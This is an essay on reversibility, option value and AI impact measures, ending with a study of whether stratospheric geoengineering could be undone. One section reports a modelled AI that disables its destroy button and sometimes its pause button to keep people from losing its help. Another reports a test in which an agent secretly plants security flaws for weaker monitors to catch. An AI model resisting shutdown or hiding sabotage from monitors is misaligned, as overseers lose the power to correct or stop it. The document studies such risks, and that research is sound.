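Economists who study conservation usually ask instead how much an option is worth to someone who will know more later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that people can develop now or later but can never restore afterwards.

Suppose the marsh is such a place and there are two periods. If it is drained, it earns 10 million euros from wheat in each period. If it is left wet, it is worth 8 million in the first period. In the second, it will be worth 16 million if it turns out to protect a town from floods and 2 million if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 9 million. Engineers will know which is true by the start of the second period.

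| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| drain now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| wait, then decide without the engineers' findings | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| wait, then decide with the findings | 8 | 13 | 21 |

In the second row, the overseers eventually drain the marsh because 10 is more than the average of 9 from keeping it. In the third row, they keep it if it protects the town and drain it if it does not, so they get 16 or 10, which averages 13. Overseers who expect the findings should therefore wait, though they would drain the marsh at once if they looked only at the averages and forgot that they would learn something.

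The gap of 3 million between the last two rows is the *quasi-option value*. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the overseers could reflood the marsh at no cost, for instance, they should drain it first and then act on the findings, for a total of 23 million.

The result has limited generality. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If the overseers could learn what they needed only by draining a field, waiting would teach them nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this option value from the value of information in the whole decision. In the example, the findings raise the value of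 waiting by 3 million but the best available total by only 1 million, from 20 to 21. Hanemann adds that some of the conclusions change if people can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it.

The overseers can do this calculation without comparing every conceivable state of the country, but they must put wheat and flood protection on one scale. They are uncertain about the river, but the model assumes they know how much a flooded town would matter. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies the idea to uncertainty about future preferences. The 16 and the 2 could then stand for how much the next generation might care about herons, without changing the arithmetic. The paper reports that, under certain conditions, the option value works like a lower discount rate, so benefits in the distant future count for more today.

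### Flexibility when tastes are unknown

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps 1979) is the most direct attempt to value flexibility by appealing to uncertainty about future tastes. It considers someone who ranks menus now and will choose one item from a menu later. This person never ranks a menu below a smaller menu it contains, and sometimes ranks two menus combined above either one alone. Someone who already knew what they would want would never rank the combined menu above both, because they would judge each menu by its best item, and the best item on the combined menu is already on one of the two.

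Kreps needs one more condition. Roughly, an option that is worth adding to a large menu must also be worth adding to any smaller menu within it. He then shows that the person ranks menus as if unsure about their own future tastes. The value of a menu *A* is

*V*(*A*) = Σ over *s* of [max over *x* in *A* of *U*(*x*, *s*)]

where *s* stands for a possible taste and *U*(*x*, *s*) for how much option *x* counts under that taste. Each taste picks its favourite from the menu, and the formula adds up the favourites.

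Suppose the villagers are equally likely to turn out to be readers, who value a library at 10 and an orchard at 2, or fruit growers, who value a library at 3 and an orchard at 9. Keeping both options open is then worth the average of 10 and 9, or 9.5. X rules out the orchard and lowers this value to 6.5, a loss of 3, while Y rules out the library and lowers it to 5.5, a loss of 4.

Describing the orchard in three colours leaves the losses at 3 and 4, because each taste takes only its best option and neither readers nor growers care about colour. If some villagers might come to treasure pink blossom, the overseers could add a third taste, and colour would then matter exactly as much as it did to those villagers. This solves the problem that made counting options fail, without anyone deciding whether the villagers ought to prefer books or fruit.

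The ranking of X and Y still depends on numbers. If the chance that the villagers become growers is *p*, the expected loss is 6*p* from X and 8(1 − *p*) from Y, so X becomes the worse action once *p* exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. The overseers also have to compare a reader's 10 with a grower's 9. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models of this kind cannot separate tastes from beliefs about how likely they are, because a taste that is twice as strong and half as likely adds the same amount to the sum. Sadowski separates them by letting choices between menus also depend on observable circumstances. The difference matters for the overseers because one official may think that growers are unlikely while another thinks that they are likely but have little at stake.

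Counting options is a special case of Kreps's formula. If there is one possible taste for each option, which gives that option a value of 1 and everything else 0, the value of a menu is the number of options on it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar connection between their penalties: under certain conditions, attainable utility preservation reduces to relative reachability when there is one reward function for each state. So a neutral count of states is equivalent to equal concern for imaginary people who each value only one state. Describing the orchard as three states, one for each colour, triples the number of these people who want an orchard.

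### Where the possible tastes come from

Kreps starts with a person's ranking of menus and infers the tastes behind it. The overseers don't yet have a ranking, so they have to start from the tastes and work toward one. Even a ranking would not identify the tastes uniquely, since different collections of preferences can fit the same comparisons, as *Ranking Sets of Objects* explains. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that any numerical ranking that never places a menu below one of its subsets can be read as extreme pessimism about future tastes. An appeal to unknown tastes therefore barely restricts how the overseers may rank plans until they say which tastes they have in mind.

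Sets of options can at least be compared without weighting the preferences people might have over them. The economist James Foster studied a unanimity rule, under which one set offers at least as much as another if its best option is at least as good according to every preference in some reference collection. For the village, keeping both orchard and library is then better than losing either, and losing two of the three blossom colours makes no difference if no preference in the collection depends on colour. This is enough to reject a plan that closes an option someone might want when another plan achieves the same result and keeps that option open. But the rule doesn't rank losing the library against losing the orchard, because readers would lose more from the first and growers from the second. It would leave most choices within a forty-year programme unranked for the same reason.

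The unanimity rule also drops Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom. If every preference in the collection puts clean water above poison, then having clean water as the only option ranks above having poison as the only option. That seems sensible, but it means the rule no longer measures choice alone.

Pattanaik and Xu later tried to combine counting with preferences. Their 1998 proposal counts an option only if a reasonable person might consider it the best available. This removes poison from the count but not the duplicates. A grower who does not care about colour regards all three orchards as tied for best, so all three count.

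All these methods depend on which preferences the overseers include. If they include every conceivable preference, unanimity will never permit giving up one option to gain another, just as Armstrong's robot could never move. If they include only the common ones, draining the widow's bath water counts as no loss. Including as varied a range of preferences as they can would not avoid the choice. When Ammann and colleagues (2025) applied Nehring and Puppe's approach to sets of preferences, using attributes such as which option comes first, the diversity of a set still depended on the number and weight of its attributes.

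The concession is still smaller than if the overseers had to decide what is good for the country. Readers and growers can accept the same collection of tastes without either side changing its mind, and they can agree that closing both options would be worse than closing one. A survey could show that hardly anyone cares about blossom colour, and history could suggest how quickly villages lose interest in libraries. But the overseers would still have to decide how much weight to give the one family that wants the pink trees, however accurate the survey was.

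## How much about human values must be settled first?

The overseers turned to reversibility hoping to judge the forty-year programme without first agreeing on what they wanted from it. They have since had to decide which variables to restore, which baseline to use and how much weight to give one family's pink trees. These decisions all depend on human values, but perhaps only on a small part of them. Researchers who design impact measures, which quantify how much an agent changes the world, disagree about how large that part is, with answers ranging from nothing to a good deal.

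### A measure without values

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, listed requirements for impact measures, including that they be *value-agnostic*, meaning that anyone can compute them without information about human goals. He argued that people want such a measure as a safeguard in case they fail to teach an AI what they value. If the safeguard depended on the same teaching, a single mistake could defeat both. He added that a completely reliable value-based measure would be as hard to build as an AI that shares human values, because an AI that minimised it would already do what people want. In July 2020 he added a note saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading measures. The note covered the whole list, so it doesn't show that he had come to think a measure must contain values.

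Turner's own proposal was attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out the definition. The designer supplies *N* auxiliary reward functions, each representing a goal that the agent could pursue but has not been given. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could expect in the long run under the *i*-th function if it took action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards discounted. Let *a*₀ be a baseline action, usually doing nothing. Then

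penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)|

and the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) ÷ Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)

where *R* is the reward for its task and *λ* sets how cautious it is. The division makes the penalty independent of the units in which the designer measures reward. Because the formula uses absolute differences, an agent that makes itself much more capable pays a penalty just as it would for a loss.

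The main experiments date from 2020. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli tested AUP in small grid worlds similar to the ones with the sushi and the box. The agents completed their tasks and avoided damage even when the auxiliary rewards were generated at random and so carried no information about what the designers wanted. In a second paper, Turner and other colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a larger simulated world based on the Game of Life. A single random auxiliary reward prevented many side effects but reduced performance modestly.

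These results were encouraging for a measure that didn't rely on human values. But the designers had also built the worlds, and they had included few objects besides those they wanted the agent to treat carefully. An agent that avoided all large changes would therefore avoid most of the damage too. A country contains many more things that an agent could change permanently without anyone objecting.

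### Keeping power instead of restoring states

Turner thought that Armstrong's bucket of water raised the wrong question. He argued that what matters is whether the agent leaves people with the power to get what they want, so that they can still direct the agent afterwards. He had not designed AUP to detect whether someone could literally undo an action, or to infer from the state of the world what people would mind. He expected a robot with AUP to walk round the bucket anyway, because kicking it would affect most auxiliary goals and the detour takes little effort.

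Suppose the designers generate 100 random auxiliary goals, and the robot could score 10 on each if it left the bucket alone. For 99 of the goals any bucketful of water will do, and kicking the bucket lowers the score to 9 because refilling takes time. The last goal requires the water now in the bucket, so its score falls to 0. The penalty is 99 + 10 = 109, or 0.109 after dividing by the total of 1,000. The designers would expect the same penalty for tap water as for the widow's bath water, because random goals are no more likely to involve one than the other. If *λ* is 1, the robot will kick both buckets if the short cut gains it more than 0.109 and spare both if it gains less.

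Turner could accept this result. The widow has lost her husband's bath water, but she can still tell the robot what to do tomorrow. He argued that real catastrophes, unlike such losses, destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals at once. If an AI seized the country's power stations, readers, fruit growers and widows would all be less able to get what they wanted.

The overseers would want this protection, but they also want to avoid losing particular things for good, and keeping control of the AI would not bring back the herons. Some goals also fail permanently after one lapse. In a discussion with Turner, one participant gave the example "never cause an instance of extreme suffering". Turner doubted that people's ultimate goals take this form, because learning of a single past instance would then permanently ruin part of the world's value for them. Yet Elliot's attachment to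 dunes that have never been mined takes roughly this form, though he thinks mining destroys only one of several sources of their value.

### Shah's conjecture

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, conjectured that no impact measure can have all three of these properties:

- It does not depend on human values.
- It prevents every catastrophic plan.
- It still lets the AI do useful things.

To show that a measure can have the first two without the third, he imagined an agent that scores at most 1 for its task and 0 for doing nothing. Every course of action except doing nothing carries a penalty of 2, so the best the agent could achieve by acting is 1 − 2 = −1, and it never acts. A penalty of 1.01 would also stop it. This penalty requires no knowledge of human values, and the agent cannot cause a disaster by acting, but nobody would build an agent that never acts. An agent with no penalty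 can be useful, and its measure also requires no knowledge of human values, but nothing keeps it safe.

Shah said that he believed the conjecture but had not proved it, and that his argument was not strong enough to convince everyone. He later described it more mildly, as a strong trade-off that designers of impact measures had not yet faced.

The conjecture's plausibility depends on whose catastrophes the measure must prevent. Shah imagined people who cared most about humans being the best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the leading professionals, would have been a catastrophe for them, though it changed very little in the physical world. Almost any useful action would be a catastrophe for some imaginable population. A value-agnostic measure scores an action the same way whoever it affects, so a measure that had to protect every imaginable population could permit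 almost nothing, and that version of the conjecture is almost certainly true.

But a measure only has to protect the people who actually exist, and a formula that contains no values might still happen to suit them. Turner hoped for such a formula. He challenged critics to describe a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, and warned that it is often hard to tell "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it". One participant answered that the most likely disaster is a gradual one, in which AI systems make the world change faster and become more complicated until people can no longer steer it. It is unclear in what sense this has more impact than the help people wanted. The overseers face the same difficulty, since the programme is supposed to change the country a great deal.

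Relying on a formula that just happens to fit human values also has a practical problem. Before trusting the formula, the overseers would want to check that it protects what people care about. To do that, they would need to know something about what people care about, even if the formula itself leaves values out.

### Part of what people want

Armstrong concluded from his bucket example that defining low impact requires knowing some human preferences. He holds that it does not require knowing all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

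In her AXRP interview, Krakovna agreed with Shah that a useful value-agnostic measure is probably impossible, but she did not think this mattered very much. Designers could build preferences into the representation they use to define the measure, the weights on the options it counts, or both. The representation determines whether the description includes the herons, and the weights determine how much their loss counts. She was unsure whether learning these preferences would be easier than learning human values in general. She suggested that one advantage of a separate low-impact term is that people could inspect it more easily than a single reward that mixes everything together.

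Both positions depend on the part being small. Suppose 20 villagers each insist that the programme preserve a different feature of their valley, and each feature is either present or absent. One villager's feature divides the possible states into two groups, but to satisfy everyone the overseers must distinguish every combination of features, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, groups. The groups are easy to describe, since twenty yes-or-no questions identify each one. Finding a plan that passes is harder. If a plan has a 10% chance of permanently changing any given feature, independently of the others, it has a 90% chance of satisfying one villager but only a 0.9²⁰ chance, about 12%, of satisfying all of them. With 100 villagers and 100 features, about one plan in 38,000 would pass. Across a whole country, the rule would reject nearly every plan, which is the fault that Shah's oversized penalty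 was meant to illustrate.

Armstrong could reply that real people share most of their concerns. If the 20 villagers name only five different features between them, there are 32 groups, and a plan has a 59% chance of passing. People probably do share concerns about floods, famine and poisoned water, and an impact measure that prevented only those would be well worth having. But this reply doesn't help with concerns that people don't share, such as the widow's. A villager who cares nothing for bath water may agree that pouring it away is a serious loss *to her* and still want the robot to take the short cut.

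The overseers could instead set a threshold and accept any plan that permanently changes at most two of the 20 features. About 68% of plans would then pass. However, the old ditch and the wooden trackway would count equally unless somebody weighted them. Ten acceptable plans in a row could also remove all 20 features. Villagers would also have a reason to list nesting herons and feeding herons separately, so that harm to the herons could count twice.

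Compensation avoids setting the weights centrally. If the company pays each villager enough to accept a loss, nobody else has to decide what the ditch is worth. The overseers would still have to find out what the villagers want, and a villager who expects to be paid has a reason to exaggerate the loss. If the widow refused every sum, somebody would have to decide whether her refusal stops the programme.

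Seeking consent would leave even more to the villagers, since each could approve or reject a plan for any reason. But if everyone has a veto, only about 12% of plans pass, as before, and if a majority decides, up to nine of the 20 villagers can lose what they insisted on. People not yet born cannot vote on a forty-year programme. The villagers would also be consenting to results that nobody can foresee, which is why the overseers wanted a test of reversibility.

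Armstrong's claim is therefore most plausible for a short list of widely shared concerns. As the overseers try to protect more of people's attachments, they need to know more about people's values and will have to choose between those attachments more often.

### An AI that tries to give people power

Turner wanted people to keep their power, but AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose measuring human power directly and making it the AI's only objective. The AI considers a wide range of goals that people might have, without trying to learn what anyone currently wants. A goal is a set of states that someone could wish to bring about, and the range must be wide enough that every possible course of events fulfils at least one goal.

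For each person and each goal, the AI estimates the probability *V* that the person would succeed, given how the AI will behave and how people with that goal usually act, including their habits and mistakes. It then calculates

*X* = Σ *V*²

over all the goals, and the person's power is log₂ *X*, measured in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty between two goals has *X* = 2, or one bit. Squaring gives more credit for reliable control. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four outcomes at a probability of one half each, has *X* = 4 × ¼ = 1, or no power at all.

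The AI adds up 1 ÷ *X* across people and tries to keep the total low over time. This gives extra weight to people with little power. Suppose two villagers have two options each, so the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If a plan leaves one of them with a single option, that villager alone contributes 1, so the total stays above 1 however many options the other gains. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect a person's last choice in this way.

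The protection weakens as the number of people grows. If 20 villagers have two options each, the total is 20 ÷ 2, or 10. A plan that leaves one villager with a single option and gives each of the other 19 three options lowers the total to 1 + 19 ÷ 3, or about 7.3, which the AI would count as an improvement.

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a grid world with one robot and one human, who stood behind a locked door. The human's goal could be any open square, and the robot never learned which. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The robot therefore learned to help without knowing what the human wanted. But the experiment had only one human, and opening a door takes nothing away from anyone else, so it could not show how the robot would divide power among people.

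*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from axioms. In both versions, attaining a goal counts for less the longer it takes. The revised version requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal. The neutrality axiom requires a person's power to depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. The paper proves results about simple models and reports no experiments.

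Its formulas contain six adjustable parameters that Heitzig and Potham call normative. One of them, *ξ*, sets how strongly the AI dislikes inequality. If everyone starts with two options and *k* ≤ 2^*ξ* − 1, no gain to *k* other people can make up for taking away one person's last choice. The 2025 formula corresponds to *ξ* = 1, which protects a person's last choice against gains to one other person. Protecting a villager against gains to 19 others requires a *ξ* of at least 4.33, and protecting one citizen against gains to the rest of a country of ten million requires at least 23.3. Choosing *ξ* therefore means deciding how much one person's last choice is worth compared with everyone else's gains.

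Choosing the goals requires another judgement, because listing the three blossom colours separately changes the result here too. A villager who can have either an orchard or a library would lose one bit of power if either became impossible. With the colours listed separately, she would lose two bits if the orchard became impossible, but only about 0.4 if the library did. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure may be distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating every state in the AI's model of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But then the result depends on how detailed the model is, and they include this level of detail among the things independent testers should try to break.

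Neutrality also removes the distinction the overseers most need, between losses that matter more and losses that matter less. Suppose a person could bring about any combination of the 20 features in the valley, and each combination is a goal. That person has 20 bits of power. Losing the ability to choose any one feature reduces that power by exactly one bit, whether the feature is the ditch or the trackway. An axiom that treats all goals alike can be applied without knowing what people care about, but it still implies that these losses matter equally.

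Some of the predicted behaviour would suit the overseers well, such as the AI sometimes asking for confirmation before carrying out an order, especially if nobody could reverse the result. In one model, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and a delay of one step lowers the value of success by 1%. The AI then asks for confirmation once, because the value of being able to command it is about 0.96 if it does so, compared with about 0.89 if it obeys at once and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice.

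The model of an off switch is less reassuring. In it, an AI that can disable both a pause button and a destroy button will usually disable only the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. It may disable the pause button too if it expects to be paused often. In one calculation, people have 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI keeps the pause button working only if it expects them to press it on fewer than about one step in 11. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that disabling a button is undesirable in these cases, since the AI does so only when it increases human power as the formula measures it. The overseers might well disagree if they wanted to end the programme in year 15, since the AI could stop them on the grounds that they would have fewer options without it.

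The overseers could use the measure only as a limit instead of giving an AI this objective. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule that long-term human power must not fall below its starting value, though they warn that it might rule out every available action. This rule would be close to "accept the plan only if it keeps enough options open", with the starting state as the baseline. It would have the same weaknesses, because the overseers would still have to choose the goals and parameters.

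### Adjusting the caution as losses appear

Overman and Bayati return to AUP and replace its auxiliary rewards with the opinions of several overseers, which may be weaker AI models. Each overseer *i* gives every proposed action a score *qᵢ*. The penalty is the total difference between the scores for that action and the scores for a default action:

Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)|

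The system chooses the action with the highest value of *U* − *λ*Δ, where *U* is the main AI's estimate of how useful the action is. The overseers don't have to agree about what is good, as long as their scores change when an action departs from the default.

In AUP the designer has to guess a suitable *λ*. Overman and Bayati adjust it after every decision. The designer defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each outcome and a target *α* for the average loss. After a loss of *ℓ*, *λ* becomes *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*), where *η* sets the size of the adjustment. Caution rises after a harmful decision and falls slowly after harmless ones. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up no higher than the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

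The proof, like Shah's example, relies on the fact that a large enough *λ* blocks every action except the default, provided that all the others have some penalty. If an action is 0.6 more useful than the default and has a penalty of 3, any *λ* of 0.2 or more blocks it. The proof also needs the default to cause no loss, which Overman and Bayati assume, so the system is safe when it takes only the default action. The adjustments then let it depart from the default as far as the target allows.

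The main test used 300 real software problems. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution, and each copy saw only four randomly chosen files from the project. The default was the least-effort solution, which never had a planted flaw.

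| Setting | Chosen solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, but with a target of 5%, it achieved only about a seventh of the improvement over the default that was possible without a penalty. With a target of 10%, the results barely changed when Overman and Bayati tried three other ways of choosing the default, and flaw rates were between 9.8% and 11.1%.

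They also tested text-based adventure games in which players can lie, steal or betray people to get ahead. Five overseers judged the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, violations averaged 10.9% with a target of 10%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty, and the reward fell only from 54 to 49.

In both tests, the designers had defined what counted as a loss. In the first it was a planted flaw, and in the second it was any of 13 kinds of violation that the player could have avoided. They also chose the default, the target and, in the games, the overseers' five concerns. The guarantee covers only the loss they define. If that definition leaves out the trackway, the system can meet its target exactly while the trackway rots.

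The method suits a long series of similar decisions whose results appear quickly. Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average. They also show that if losses take up to *D* decisions to appear, the guaranteed limit on the average rises by *D* divided by the number of decisions so far. If the overseers made one decision a year for 40 years and damage took 20 years to appear, the limit would rise by 20 ÷ 40, or 50 percentage points. The overseers could cancel this increase by starting with a *λ* that is 20*η* above the level that forces the default. But with a target of 5%, each harmless year would lower *λ* by only 0.05*η*, so the system would still be choosing the default after 40 years.

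## Would cooling the planet with stratospheric particles be reversible?

Unlike the forty-year programme, which is invented, *solar geoengineering* is a real proposal that researchers have studied for years. Also called solar radiation modification, it would cool the whole planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the version researchers understand best, aircraft would release tiny particles, or a gas that turns into particles, into the stratosphere. This layer of the atmosphere begins about 8 kilometres up near the poles and about 20 kilometres up in the tropics.

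Nobody has put particles into the stratosphere on a scale that would affect the climate. WAMC's *A solar geoengineering company* (2026) reports that Stardust Solutions, a company founded in 2023, has raised $75 million and is still testing its materials in the laboratory. In May 2026 the company disclosed that its particles are made of silica and are half a micron across. In E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, its chief executive said governments would consider the technology only if the company proved it "safe, practical, and controllable". Being able to turn the flow of particles up or down is one kind of control, but calling the programme reversible would also require saying who could undo what, how closely the result would match which baseline, how soon and at what cost.

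### What Pinatubo showed

In 1991 Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turned into reflective sulphate particles. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) puts the peak cooling of the Earth's surface at around 0.3 °C, while Scientific American's *It's Time to Engineer the Sky* gives about 0.5 °C. The cooling faded within a few years as the particles fell out of the stratosphere.

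Particles usually stay in the stratosphere for one to two years, compared with days or weeks in the air below, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. The Royal Society estimates that cooling the planet by 1 °C would take about 1,800 flights a day, each carrying 15 tonnes. That adds up to nearly 10 million tonnes a year, or two-thirds of what the Pinatubo eruption released, for as long as people wanted the cooling.

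The Pinatubo eruption is good evidence that the particles go away by themselves. It is much weaker evidence about what would remain after fifty years of cooling. Land cools quickly after an eruption, but Pinatubo's particles were gone before the slower oceans had adjusted to them. Steady injections would also produce larger particles, which reflect sunlight less efficiently and fall out sooner.

### Stopping and undoing

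The main reason to think the method is reversible is that the particles are short-lived. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, call the common claim that nobody could stop the method once it had started "just not accurate". The Royal Society expects the climate to return close to what it would have been without the particles within one or two decades of stopping.

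Other writers deny that stopping would be so easy. Parker and Irvine cite a long list of papers and articles claiming that people would have to keep particles in the stratosphere for centuries or even millennia, because stopping would be too dangerous. Some scholars call this *lock-in*. Both sides accept that people could ground the aircraft, and they disagree only about what would happen next.

The particles would thin out first. If their number falls by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, each year, 92% are left after one month and 50% after a little over eight months. The temperature would rise more slowly, because the oceans take time to warm.

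Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, measured the rebound in eleven climate models. In each model, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year while the researchers dimmed the sun to offset it. After fifty years they abruptly stopped the dimming and ran the model for another twenty. When the dimming stopped, average warming above preindustrial levels was 0.12 °C in the dimmed runs and 1.33 °C in runs with the same carbon dioxide but no dimming, so the dimming was masking about 1.2 °C of warming.

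That gap shrank by nearly two-thirds every 6.3 years, on average. In the first decade after the stop, the planet warmed about four times as fast as in the runs without dimming. By the second decade, ten of the eleven models were still 0.01 to 0.37 °C cooler than in those runs, and one was 0.05 °C warmer. Jones and colleagues attribute the average shortfall of 0.19 °C to the oceans, which had taken up less heat during the fifty cool years.

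Whether a shortfall of that size matters depends on the tolerance. All eleven models recovered to within 0.4 °C, but only five recovered to within 0.16 °C, the tolerance that Schwinger and colleagues took from natural fluctuations. The experiment is also highly idealised, since it dims the sun instead of adding particles, and Jones and colleagues warn that it does not predict what would happen in practice.

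### Which differences count

Global mean temperature is the easiest thing to restore. Enough particles could bring it back to its earlier level, and by that measure alone they could reverse global warming. But the carbon dioxide would still be there, and the oceans would go on becoming more acidic. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) reports that, according to computer models, the method could cool the Earth but would not restore its preindustrial climate. People who say that the particles would undo climate change, or that stopping would undo the particles' effects, are relying on a description that leaves out most of the climate.

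Reversibility is harder to judge for rainfall than for temperature, and for regional rainfall any answer would be a guess. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, global rainfall recovered almost completely, much as temperature did. But farmers depend on local rain, and the models' results agreed much less on where rainfall would change after the intervention ended. The Royal Society also finds it uncertain which regions would get wetter or drier while the particles were in the stratosphere.

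Ozone falls between the two. Sulphate particles provide surfaces for chemical reactions that destroy it, and the damage from those reactions should ease as the particles fall out. The slightly hazier sky and warmer stratosphere, which SRM360's *Stratospheric aerosol injection* lists among the side effects, should also fade. The ozone layer would probably recover in time, but the Royal Society says researchers still do not know the effect on ozone well. If thinner ozone let through more ultraviolet light in the meantime, any skin cancers this caused would not go away when the particles fell out.

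Extinction, like death, cannot be reversed, and trying to undo the programme by stopping it could itself cause extinctions. The Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Geoengineering and Biodiversity* describes a study of a scenario in which aircraft, or something like them, put 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere every year from 2020 to 2070 and then stopped. After the stop, species would have to move almost three times as fast to stay in a suitable climate as they would under warming without geoengineering. Many would probably die out.

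According to the same article, the cooling could help protect coral reefs from heat. If a reef survived only because of the programme, its survival would also be a lasting difference, and hardly anyone would want to reverse it. A complete list of the programme's permanent effects would include both harmful and beneficial ones, so its length would be a poor measure of the harm done.

### Which climate to go back to

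In the results from Jones and colleagues, whether stopping the dimming counts as a reversal depends on the baseline. In the second decade after the stop, the planet was on average 0.19 °C cooler than it would have been without the dimming, so stopping nearly restored the temperature by that measure. But the planet was also about 1.7 °C warmer than when the dimming began, because carbon dioxide had kept rising throughout, so stopping moved the temperature away from its starting level. To get the starting climate back without particles, people would also have to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

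Those 1.7 degrees of warming came from emissions that the programme was masking, which is a good reason to use the world without the programme as the baseline. But the models make this baseline look more certain than it is, because they give both runs the same carbon dioxide. The Royal Society reports a concern that even considering the method could weaken efforts to cut emissions. Suppose fifty years of artificial cooling led people to emit enough extra carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 0.3 °C. Stopping would then leave the planet 0.3 °C warmer than if the programme had never begun. If governments instead used the time to cut emissions faster, the planet could end up cooler. Climate models can't determine which would happen, because that depends on what governments do.

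Nobody could observe the climate that would have existed without the particles. The Royal Society shows four simulations of temperatures in Beijing with the same emissions and the same particle injections from 2035, differing only in natural variability. Over the first ten years of injections, one shows what looks like rebound warming and another shows what looks like recovery. A resident could not tell from local temperatures whether the programme was working, let alone whether stopping it had reversed its effects.

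Once the programme is large, skipping a year's flights is an even worse baseline for judging that year's flights. After fifty years, skipping them would cause rapid warming, so almost any plan looks better than the default, as in the example of the car on the highway.

### How slowly, and by whom

Most of the worry about stopping concerns how fast the planet would then warm. *Termination shock* is the usual name for a rapid and substantial rise in temperature after a large programme ends. *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (2014) simulated a sudden stop after years of continued emissions and found abrupt, sustained warming across land areas.

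If reversibility depended only on where the climate ends up, suddenly stopping the particle injections would count as a success, because it brings the temperature back faster than any other method. The damage caused along the way counts against reversibility only if the definition also includes the harm done by reversing. Reversing faster would then help meet a deadline but cause more damage.

Parker and Irvine argue that people could avoid the shock by reducing the particles gradually. They take 0.2 °C per decade as an acceptable rate, roughly the fastest warming expected in a scenario with deep emission cuts. At that rate, phasing out the particles would take fifty years for each degree of cooling. Undoing the 1.2 °C in Jones and colleagues' experiment would take sixty years, longer than the dimming lasted.

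The extra warming from a phase-out also adds to whatever warming is already happening. In the runs without dimming, the planet warmed by about 0.27 °C per decade. Adding the phase-out's 0.2 °C gives 0.47 °C per decade, close to the 0.5 °C that Parker and Irvine say most people regard as dangerously fast. So the reply works well only if emissions have already fallen a long way. The Royal Society describes plans of this kind, in which the particles mask a temporary peak in warming while people cut emissions and remove carbon dioxide. The particles would then have less and less warming to mask, and the last flights could end without much effect.

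A phase-out also requires someone to continue the flights for decades after deciding to stop. Parker and Irvine think this is feasible. They estimate that China or the United States could lose 70% of its economy and still fund the whole programme with less than 1% of what remained. An interruption of a few months would do little harm if somebody restarted the flights in time, so a stop is reversible for a while. Truthdig's *Using Aerosols as Planetary 'Sunscreen' Would Be Huge Risk* reports the less hopeful view that large droughts or floods could lead people to blame the programme and demand that it end immediately. Trisos, who worked on the study of species, told the University of Maryland that he hoped any project would start and end slowly, but that political turmoil might force a sudden stop. His co-author Alan Robock added that even a gradual end carries several risks.

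Small programmes mostly avoid this problem. About half of the eventual warming appears within ten years of a stop, so a programme that masks less than 0.4 °C of warming could stop abruptly without adding more than about 0.2 °C in the following decade. Reversibility therefore depends on how much warming the programme masks. A government could approve a programme because it was easy to end, then gradually enlarge it until it was hard to end.

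Reversibility depends as much on who is trying to stop the programme as on how fast they stop it. Parker and Irvine find that if many countries can launch particles, none of them can end the programme alone, because the others can replace whatever it withdraws. They regard this as protection against termination shock but acknowledge that it is "a double-edged sword", because a minority of countries that suffered serious harm, or conceivably even a majority, might be unable to stop the programme. For those countries, the programme would be irreversible even if the countries running it could end it whenever they liked.

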